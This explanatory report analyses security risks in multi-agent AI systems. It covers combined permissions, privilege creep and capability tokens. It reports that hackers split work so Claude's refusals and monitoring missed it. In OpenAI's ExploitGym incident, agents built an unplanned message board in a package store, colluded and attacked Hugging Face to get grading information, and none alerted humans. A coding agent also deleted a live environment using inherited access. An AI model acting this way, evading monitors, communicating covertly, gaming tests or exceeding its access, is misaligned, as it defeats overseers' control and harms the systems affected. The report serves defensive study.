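Ash's owner would obviously have objected to the reset, but other harmful combinations are harder to recognise. Suppose an agent is allowed to look up the average salary of any group of at least nine people, but not any one person's salary. It asks for the average of a ten-person team and gets $62,000. It then asks for the average without the team's newest member and gets $60,000. The ten salaries add up to $620,000 and the nine without the newest member add up to $540,000, so the newest member earns $80,000. The agent was allowed to ask both questions, and nothing in the access matrix has changed.

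This is semantic privilege escalation, since the operator authorised each question but not what the two answers reveal together. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines escalation more narrowly, as an action outside a permitted set, and assumes that agents do this only when hostile input prompts them. A monitor that used this definition would not flag the salary agent.

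The broader definition covers more of the harm but is harder to enforce, because it depends on what the operator intended, and operators rarely write that down in full. A company also cannot test every combination, because an agent with 20 permitted calls can make 3.2 million sequences of five calls and about 10 trillion sequences of ten.

There is still a limit to what agents can do by combining permissions. If none of them is connected to a bank, they cannot make a payment through any sequence of steps, unless they persuade someone outside the group to make it.

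### Searching for dangerous combinations in advance

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to look for harmful combinations of permissions before the agents start work. Parisel argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses two problems. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent that cannot open a file itself can approve another agent's request to open it. The second is composition, where an agent's reach depends partly on what it can get other agents to do.

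The method starts with a map of influence. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map includes this influence only if it connects permissions that are far enough apart in the company's structure. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do, plus everything that the agents it can influence may do, directly or through others. The method flags a pair of agents if any of these is true:

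- one can approve the other's access and can also influence what the other does;
- one can approve the other's access, and the other can influence that decision;
- one can influence the other, and their combined reach covers areas that the company has decided to keep separate.

In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests access to a restricted release. It cannot approve its own request, but it writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. A review of each agent's permissions would show that only the second agent can approve access, but not that the first can influence the decision.

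A computer can do this search fairly quickly because the search covers only the current permissions. The 1976 question is much harder to answer because it covers every way the permissions could change. A company would have to repeat Parisel's search whenever its permissions or workflows changed, which could be very often if its agents start other agents.

The search can also raise false alarms, because it assumes that any two agents that exchange messages can influence each other, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. It can miss real problems too, because it leaves out influence between agents whose permissions are close together. In Parisel's example, the cut-off is about 0.22, the distance between certain finance and engineering resources, while two resources within finance are at most about 0.05 apart. The search would therefore not flag a team of payment agents that worked entirely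 within finance, even if one false invoice could get past all of them.

### Seven agents and seven chances

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, measured how often attacks succeeded as they added agents. They gave the agents prepared malicious instructions, and each agent proposed actions to a controller that could carry them out on the host computer. The table compares two rules for the controller. It also gives the expected attack success rate under the looser rule if each agent independently had a 24% chance of failing.

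| Agents | Any one agent can trigger an action | Expected from independent failures | At least half must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 33% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 41% |
| 7 | 86% | 85% | 48% |

The rise from 24% to 86% may look like evidence that the agents' permissions combined into something more dangerous. But the expected figures come from a simple formula for repeated chances,

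1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance that one agent fails and *n* is the number of agents. The formula matches the results almost exactly. An attacker who faced seven agents had seven chances to find one that would fail, and that one could do the damage alone. Adding agents was dangerous in this system, but not because their permissions combined.

Requiring agreement reduced the risk, but the reported 48% failure rate is too high to follow from a 24% failure rate for each agent. If seven agents failed independently at that rate, four or more would fail together in only about 6% of trials. Shared weaknesses could raise that figure to at most 42%, because an average of 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 agents would fail per trial, and 1.68 / 4 = 0.42. Either the agents were easier to compromise in groups, or the two columns do not measure quite the same thing. The study is therefore good evidence that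 letting any agent trigger an action is risky, but weak evidence about how much a majority vote helps.

Jamshidi and colleagues also measured "privilege drift", the unintended growth in the credentials and actions available to an agent. It averaged 0.03 in normal use and 0.21 under attack. Defences reduced the average under attack to 0.09 but did not help against hidden instructions. These results come from one self-hosted system, older models and attacks that could not adapt to the defences, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

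### Splitting a task to hide its purpose

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the hackers had Claude divide the work into tasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. Splitting the work this way got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

Unlike in the salary example, the hackers' targets had never given them access, so the campaign as a whole plainly broke the rules. Only the separate requests to Claude looked acceptable. A person also chose the harmful goal, and the agents doing each part did not need to know it. The case is strong evidence that checking each agent's work separately can miss a harmful plan, but it doesn't show that agents would come up with one on their own.

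The Foundation's William Anderson cites research in which monitors that read each agent's record separately failed to detect tasks split among agents, and he believes all current monitoring reads records separately. A developer could instead examine everything one customer's agents do, but the customer could spread the work over several accounts or give part of it to another company's model.

Developers can also block whole subjects, such as the riskiest kinds of security work, so that even a harmless-looking part of an attack gets no answer. Anderson points out that people could still split up harmful tasks in other subjects. Blocking also hinders legitimate users, because a company testing its own defences may need to ask many of the same questions as a hacker.

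### Authority that can only shrink

One defence is to ensure that an agent can never pass on more authority than it received. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) build such a system from a modern form of capability, a digital token that carries a list of restrictions.

Suppose a user asks several agents to find out who leads a project. A central service works out which permissions the question seems to need and issues a token granting them. The first agent adds the restriction "projects only" and passes the token to a second. The second adds "read only" and passes it to a third, which searches the database. If the third agent mistakenly tries to delete the project, the database rejects the request.

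The token also carries a signature, which each agent updates when it adds a restriction. If *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, the signatures are

*s*₀ = *H*(secret, request number)

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "projects only")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "read only")

The third agent receives the list of restrictions and *s*₂. To remove "read only" it would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. The central service has the secret, so it can recalculate the whole chain and detect any change.

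This makes one version of the 1976 question easy to answer. To find out whether any agent could use this token to delete a record, a reviewer only has to check whether the original token allowed deletion, however many agents the first one starts. Harrison and colleagues asked whether natural restrictions on a system could make the safety question solvable, and a rule that authority can only shrink is a good candidate for such a restriction.

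Veski and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking tokens does not help much if the first one is too broad. In their tests, the central service chose exactly the right permissions for about 90% of requests. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had if the user had passed on all of their own. The design accounts for models that reason badly or follow malicious instructions, but it assumes that the software around each model passes tokens on correctly.

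The rule also doesn't account for what an agent can do by combining tokens. Suppose one token lets an agent read the payroll and another, from a different request, lets it post on the company's website. Even if each token shrank correctly, an agent that holds both can publish everyone's salary. A single token that allows both actions creates the same danger. The rule doesn't limit totals either, so an agent could pass its full spending allowance to each of ten others.

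Tokens also control access to data better than they control what happens to it afterwards. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent may keep a copy of data after losing access to the original. An agent may also have permission to read a document but not to send it to anyone, so a system has to check both reading and sending, and record where the information came from.

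### Guarantees over sequences of actions

To rule out harmful combinations, a company would have to show that no series of permitted actions, by any of its agents, can lead to a result it has forbidden. Some researchers are building monitors that record past actions and reject any step that would complete a forbidden combination. In the salary example, the monitor would record the first average and block the second. Zhou and Zhang note that these monitors work only if they can observe the relevant steps.

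One system in their survey, Bounded Agents, has a formal result about combinations of actions. The result assumes that the company has set adequate restrictions and that the system decides on actions one at a time. Both assumptions could fail. A company might not realise that two averages can reveal a salary, and so not forbid the combination. Two agents might also request one average each at the same moment, and two copies of the monitor might each approve one request before receiving any record of the other.

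Some sequences also take a long time. *A Systematic Survey* gives the hypothetical example of a customer-service agent that reads a hidden instruction in a customer's document and saves it to memory. Six weeks later, in a separate session, the agent follows the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund. The records of both sessions look normal. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that develop over several sessions.

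A convincing test would use a working system with real tools and lasting memory, in which agents can start other agents. Skilled attackers would have weeks to look for harmful combinations while the agents kept doing useful work. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to look for unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as those that occur during the test. If a monitor passed such a test using rules that a company could realistically write, we would have much better reason to trust groups of agents with narrow permissions. If attackers kept finding combinations that nobody had thought to forbid, companies would need other ways to limit the damage.

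## Whether instances act together without being told to

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, people chose the targets and Claude agents carried out the work. Limits on each agent would be tested more severely if agents found one another and agreed on a joint plan that no person had asked for.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues had forecast this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), which treats collusion as one of the main ways groups of agents can go wrong. It also discusses "emergent agency", in which a group starts to act like an agent in its own right. The Cooperative AI Foundation quotes the paper's warning that agents together might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

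New capabilities and new goals in a group of agents need separate evidence. If ten agents each want to cheat on a test and can do so only by pooling what they know, the group has a new capability but no new goal. The Foundation's William Anderson expects groups to form around ambitious goals in particular, because an agent that wants something modest can usually get it alone.

### A message board that nobody planned

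In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, which was meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. But the agents shared one service, an internal store of software packages, and some of them used it to post messages to each other.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records.

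The main board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers hoped to find information there about how ExploitGym graded their answers.

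Agents had made an earlier board like this one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a training run had started leaving one another notes in the package store in May. OpenAI erased the notes when it replaced the store on July 6, before incident responders had understood the notes' importance. Agents built the new board two days later.

### How the agents organised themselves

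The agents soon divided the work. Some with identical tasks formed teams, while others built tools that all the agents could use. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and a few acted as coordinators and assigned lanes to the others.

The most active coordinator in the first days inherited its role from the board's founder. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the founder, but it could use much more computing before it had to stop. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it went on to issue hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed part of their work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. (With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.)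 The coordinator had influence because other agents did what it asked, although no person had given it authority over them.

The agents also developed rules for sharing. An agent could write HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not answer. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The agent in charge later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then treated silence as consent. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys.

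Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments could end an agent's run or make its task unsolvable, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to look for volunteers with little budget left. When one volunteer never reported back, others warned everyone not to repeat its test. Another agent worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but agreed to go ahead after others urged it to.

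This looks like altruism, though the sacrifice was often small. Many volunteers had almost used up their budgets or believed the grader would fail them anyway. The limits on each agent's running time may even have helped the group by regularly producing agents with little to lose.

### What the group could do and what it wanted

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Part of the reason is that an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so only other agents can observe what happens next. Wijk and colleagues are less sure how much the agents' organisation helped overall. In the period studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and some of the coordination may have distracted them.

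An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also suggests caution about the benefits of organisation. Researchers asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents that searched assigned parts of the code independently. The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group's main advantage was looking in different places.

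The evidence for a group goal is weaker than the evidence for a group capability. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. In its classification, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had received an assignment or mentioned a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Most of the agents therefore had a reason of their own to take part.

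According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted to steal the solutions, while OpenAI reported that most of them already had the right answer but believed the grader also required a particular method. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given. Anderson finds only mixed support for his forecast in this case, because the group never moved on to a more ambitious goal.

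More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. Some refused, and *Deviant Machines* quotes one that called it "clearly unethical", but their refusals did not stop the others. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher outside OpenAI, and obeyed when a second agent vetoed this as manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Among human employees, by contrast, tips expose more frauds than any other method in the ACFE survey.

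### How far the incident generalises

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares also depend on how many instances of each model OpenAI had started and how long it let them run, so the 95% figure is not enough on its own to show that copies of one model join in together.

The research model had also learned to collaborate during training, and a model that hadn't might have ignored the board. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents in training used improvised channels instead, and training reinforced the habit. In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

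The tasks mattered too. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that could finish their work mostly had no reason to look for help. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. So the 90% who joined the attack came from a largely self-selected group. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had started.

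OpenAI later tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the rate to less than 1% of its original level. The test measured attacks, not cooperation, but it shows how much behaviour can change while the weights stay the same.

The incident is also a poor example of permitted actions adding up to a forbidden one, because the agents broke through security controls at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Only the first step fits the pattern, since agents could post on the board with the permission they needed to install software. A reviewer who checked that permission against the principle of least privilege would probably have approved it.

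Early on July 12, many agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. Stopping coordinators may slow a group down, but the episode is weak evidence for time limits set in advance. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs before their budgets ran out, and the attack had also produced little that the agents could use. The board's founder had already reduced the effect of its own time limit by passing its notes to a successor.

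All these findings depend heavily on AI analysis. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent records, most of them very long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read them. They caught the model making mistakes and warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The message counts come from simpler methods and are more reliable than the accounts of motives.

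### The incident and Drexler's conditions

Drexler's six conditions for collusion fit the case fairly well:

| Condition | What happened in July 2026 | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 1,200 agents used the board, out of tens of thousands | Harder |
| Defectors | About 700 agents were enough, and those who refused could not stop them | Easier |
| Similarity | About 95% of the attackers ran on one model, and most on the board had similar problems | Easier |
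| Communication | Any agent that found the board could read it and post | Easier |
| Repetition | Agents dealt with one another for days under names they had chosen | Easier |
| Shared knowledge | They all read the same board and knew that others did too | Easier |

OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, which would have made it hard for them to communicate and prevented them from having repeated dealings or shared knowledge. The board, a channel OpenAI had not planned, changed all three conditions.

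Even the large number of agents may have helped the plan, by making it more likely that one would open a board and that enough others would find it. But because all five conditions favored the plan, this single case cannot show which mattered most.

### Agents on an abandoned wiki

A second case came to light in September 2026. Agents had been writing on a public programming wiki that people had edited only about twenty times in ten years. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) puts the agents' total at about 17,000 edits, made under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. The people who reported the case believe it is unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

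*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs how the agents could have ended up on the same wiki pages. They based page names on details of their task, so a new agent could find the right part of the wiki without having read any of it. On one day in June, three agents independently created pages whose names began with the same task label. How the agents learned of the wiki is unclear.

Newcomers also seemed to copy what they found. When a page already contained a certain label for the current round of work, 92% of newcomers used that label in their first line, compared with 36% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that they copied the label, because agents that reached different pages may have differed in other ways, but an experiment has since found a similar effect.

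### Experiments with copies and mixed groups

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, measured how this kind of cooperation grows with the number of copies of a model. Each copy took the same four-question quiz and had notes with two of the answers. The instructions forbade sharing. All the copies could edit a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's answer only by guessing the exact page title. Nobody told the copies that the other players ran on the same model.

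The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on the wiki and used it. Averaged over five models, the rate rose from 17% of possible cases with two copies to 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate for individual models ranged from 13% to 93%.

Much of the rise does not require copies to become more willing to break the rule, because more copies give more chances of a match, just as seven agents gave an attacker seven chances. Suppose each copy that knows an answer has an independent 10% chance of posting it under the title that another copy opens. The chance of finding the answer there is then 10% if one copy knows it and 57% if eight do. Actual rates rise more slowly because some copies choose titles that few others use. Tan and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict the results for groups of up to 16 copies from the behaviour of pairs, typically to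 within 2 percentage points.

In larger groups, most models cooperated more than this predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had written. The researchers showed pairs of copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B a page from a game played by 64 copies. The share of copies that then posted their own answers rose from 20% to 63%. The weights were identical in both cases, so the page must have caused the difference.

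Pairs of agents cooperated less when they ran different models. Two copies of Gemma chose the same page title 64% of the time and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time, but one copy of each matched only 5% of the time. But adding four copies of Qwen3-8B to a group of four Gemma copies made almost no difference to how often the Gemma copies used forbidden answers, which was 50% of cases in the mixed group and 52% in the group of Gemma alone.

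In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never used one another's answers while the rule was in place, but did so in 55% of cases without it. Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never did, with or without the rule. More capable models did not cooperate more. However, Tan and colleagues ran their largest groups only with fairly small models, and their test was a quiz, which is far simpler than a joint attack.

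Two attempts to reproduce the start of the July incident had mixed results. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which could not finish their task because another agent held the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted a request. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. No agent handed over a key in any run, because none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board. These agents had the same weights as the ones asking for help, but they had no problem of their own that would lead them to check it.

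In another test by Wang and colleagues, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted despite a rule against messaging others. That test also added a sentence about scoring, so it cannot show whether the rule had any effect.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tested one agent at a time, with a program imitating the others. They found it hard to get agents to ask for help, even after leaving notes suggesting that others had succeeded at similar tasks. Agents asked much more often when told they had been trained to collaborate. In a related test, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 mentioned other agents in its reasoning 2% of the time, while its successor GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often shared what it had found.

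*Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel without suggesting that they use it against anyone. With 58% of the models tested, the pair gained at least some advantage over the group, but other AI models judging their behaviour found clear collusion in only 11%. The 58% is weak evidence, since about half of the models might show some advantage by chance.

### Acting alike and acting together

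Copies can make the same choice without cooperating. When Anthropic's researchers started 30 agents on a programming project at once, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name. In a pricing game with three to eight competing sellers, the agents' matching choices amounted to collusion. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The sellers also had identical costs and instructions, so shared weights may not be the only reason their prices matched.

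The same researchers found that instances of one model can work against each other when their instructions conflict, even though they share the same weights. They gave three instances the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The instances soon began sabotaging one another's work, and in many runs one of them locked the others out. Across 120 runs with each model, most conflicts between instances of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those between instances of the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Newer models may therefore be better at resolving such conflicts.

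### Separating shared weights from shared circumstances

In most of these experiments, the copies had the same weights and faced much the same situation. Tan and colleagues compared single-model groups with mixed ones, but their agents had to guess where on the wiki to meet, which favours copies that think of the same titles. On the OpenAI board, agents could see one another's messages without guessing a name. Repeating the quiz but giving agents a list of pages would test whether shared weights matter only for finding a meeting place. If so, mixed groups should cooperate about as much as groups of copies.

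A fuller experiment would give groups of agents a visible board and a forbidden project that takes several agents to carry out. Some groups would be copies of one model, and others would mix unrelated models that each cooperate readily with their own copies. Some groups of each kind would get impossible tasks, and others would get tasks they could finish.

If groups of copies joined the project more often than mixed groups with the same tasks, that would be good evidence that shared weights have an effect. If both kinds of group joined equally often when their tasks were impossible and rarely otherwise, the impossible tasks would be the better explanation, and buying models from different developers would give little protection. The researchers could also compare two versions of one model, only one of which had learned to collaborate in training.

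An experiment to test whether instances act together without being told to would need many separate groups under each condition. The first message on a message board can change what every later agent does, so a thousand agents on one board are closer to a single observation than to a thousand.

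## Whether small permissions pile up over time

The OpenAI agents had to break through security controls to extend their reach, which they did within days. An agent's reach can also grow over months or years while everyone follows the rules, as it gradually accumulates permissions. This is called privilege creep, and security staff had seen it in human employees long before companies had agents.

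An accountant who moves from payroll to purchasing, for example, needs the purchasing system on her first day and will complain if she can't open it, but nobody will complain that she can still open the payroll files. A manager who removes her old access might interrupt a task that still depends on it, and will get no thanks if the removal goes smoothly.

### What access audits find

The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited Customs and Border Protection and found that 17% of employees who had changed positions still had access they no longer needed. The agency had also failed to promptly disable 20% of a sample of departed employees' accounts, according to ExecutiveGov, and could not verify that required access reviews were done. FedScoop reports that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could use one powerful service account, which let them change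 passwords and system permissions. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, and many AI agents run on such accounts.

Unneeded access is easier to catch when employees leave than when they change jobs within an organization. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency left 263 departed employees' accounts open too long, its backup controls caught 214 of them, according to HSToday. But the agency had no process for removing unneeded access from the 2,797 people who had changed offices. Software can detect a departed employee's account because it goes quiet, but a person in a new job keeps logging in, as does an agent that moves to a new task.

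HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access* reports similar audit findings at two immigration agencies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) found that the tax service did not consistently remove access from employees on administrative leave, and MeriTalk's *GAO Flags New IRS Security Gaps* mentions that it also failed to review permissions regularly. These audits show that agencies often fail to remove access, but they don't measure how quickly access grows. Removal can also work, since 83% of transferred employees at Customs and Border Protection did not keep unneeded access.

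Two security vendors, Oso and Cyera, examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers and reported that 96% went unused over 90 days. Much of that comes from people who never open an application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. The 17% is a better guide to how far access exceeds a person's work, though a 90-day window will miss some yearly tasks. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access. More than 80% of the access came from fixed bundles, so workers probably received some of the excess on their first day instead of accumulating it over time.

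### A model of grants and withdrawals

Suppose an agent receives *g* new permissions each month, and the company withdraws each existing one with probability *r*. If the agent has *S* permissions this month, next month it will have on average

*S* × (1 − *r*) + *g*

The stock stops growing when monthly withdrawals, *rS*, equal monthly grants, *g*, which happens at *S* = *g*/*r*. An agent that starts with nothing will have this many permissions after *n* months:

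(*g*/*r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)

If the agent is granted two permissions a month and each has a 5% chance of being withdrawn every month, it has about 18 permissions after a year and 38 after five years, and the number levels off at 40. If none are withdrawn, it has 120 after five years and the number keeps rising.

The number of permissions levels off only because removals increase along with it. Reviewers with limited time may instead remove a fixed number, however many there are. If they remove one a month while the company grants two, the total grows by one a month for as long as the agent runs. The figure of 40 is for one agent, so a company with a thousand agents would have 40,000 permissions to track.

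A count of permissions is a crude measure of power, since the right to move money may matter more than the right to read thirty calendars. But a reviewer looking for harmful combinations has to consider pairs of permissions, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of permissions. Going from 40 permissions to 120 raises the number of pairs from 780 to 7,140.

Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates this with an invented agent that writes quarterly audit reports. At first it can only read financial records, read cloud costs and write a summary. Over three months, its developers add access to pay data, then a tax filing service, then email. Each addition makes sense, but the agent can now email everyone's salary to a stranger. To notice this risk, whoever approved email in the third month would have had to remember that the agent gained access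 to pay data in the first. Four other agents gain permissions in the same way, and the group's total rises from 13 to 47.

### How agents accumulate access

AI agents often start with an existing account, whereas a new employee normally gets a new one. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that 43% of surveyed organisations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a person's identity. Such an agent receives years of accumulated access on its first day. People leave most of their permissions unused partly because they are busy, but an agent that runs around the clock may use more of them.

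In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases and classed 44 as cases in which authority granted for one purpose extended to others. In one, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The databases collect cases that drew public attention, so 44 in 695 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

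Agents also leave credentials behind when people stop using them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems. Of those still switched on, 76% had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180 days. The 180-day figure is better evidence of disuse because some agents run only once a quarter. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start if an outsider sent a request to the right web address. Arrakis's chief executive said these agents aren't removed because most companies have no one responsible for them.

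An agent can still have information from a source after its access to that source is withdrawn. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 software repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. Copilot was drawing on saved copies, which included passwords and keys that could open other systems.

Agents can also save notes and write reusable procedures, often called skills, that affect their later work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that harmless material can become unsafe when an agent starts using it for a new purpose. A remark in a document might become a note, then a rule, then a step in a procedure that sends payments. No administrator granted the remark any authority, so an access audit would not list it.

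### How often people let agents act without asking

Many agents ask a person before each risky step, which should slow the growth of their authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default. Its users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably safe, and users were not agreeing to everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them.

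Anthropic tested whether people read permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

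Users can also give an agent standing permission, so that it no longer asks each time. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, for example by permitting every program written in Python. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. This is among the most direct evidence that users grant standing permissions to agents faster than they withdraw them, although it counts users who have a rule, not how many rules each user adds or deletes.

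People also grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's measurements from February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic saw "a steady accumulation of trust" in these figures (the text also appears as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026), but cautioned that some users may only have been changing a default they disliked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before their 750th session.

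Other evidence fits the view that people are tired of being asked for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched off approvals. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the request.

Companies report a similar change. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an executive at Illumio, a security vendor, who says companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Another vendor, Syskit, surveyed 327 managers responsible for Microsoft 365 and found that 43% had fully reviewed permissions before introducing AI tools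 (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). Both vendors sell products that address the problem, and both surveys rely on managers' own accounts.

### Agents that change themselves

An operator can expand what an agent can do by adding tools, but some agents can do this themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs a software package can then do whatever the package can do. One installation therefore affects every later action in the session.

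Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe how this could happen in steps. A user asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent saves some of the test's output as a general rule, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. Each change may help with the work. But the user assessed the original agent, and if the original grant stays in force, a rather different agent is now using it. Even an agent that has not changed at all can outgrow its grant, because releasing software has more serious consequences than testing it. (*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies the same pattern within a single task.)

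Copying makes the problem worse. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two improved versions of itself. A reviewer finds that each version stays within the original limits and gives it the original grant, so the two versions together can now spend 200 units. If every version did the same, after ten rounds there would be 1,024 versions with a joint limit of 102,400 units, even though every check was correct.

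Withdrawing permissions can fail here too. A version that was offline when the company revoked the original grant may come back with a saved copy of that grant. If the company restores an old version after a fault, that version may regain a budget it has already spent.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger that the agents cannot alter. When an agent splits, its successors share what remains of its budget, and the ledger retires the old version at the same moment it activates the new ones. A restored version counts as new and gets no budget back. Zhu and Wang proved that the ledger keeps the total within the original grant, provided every protected action passes through it. Tokens that can only shrink do not limit the total this way.

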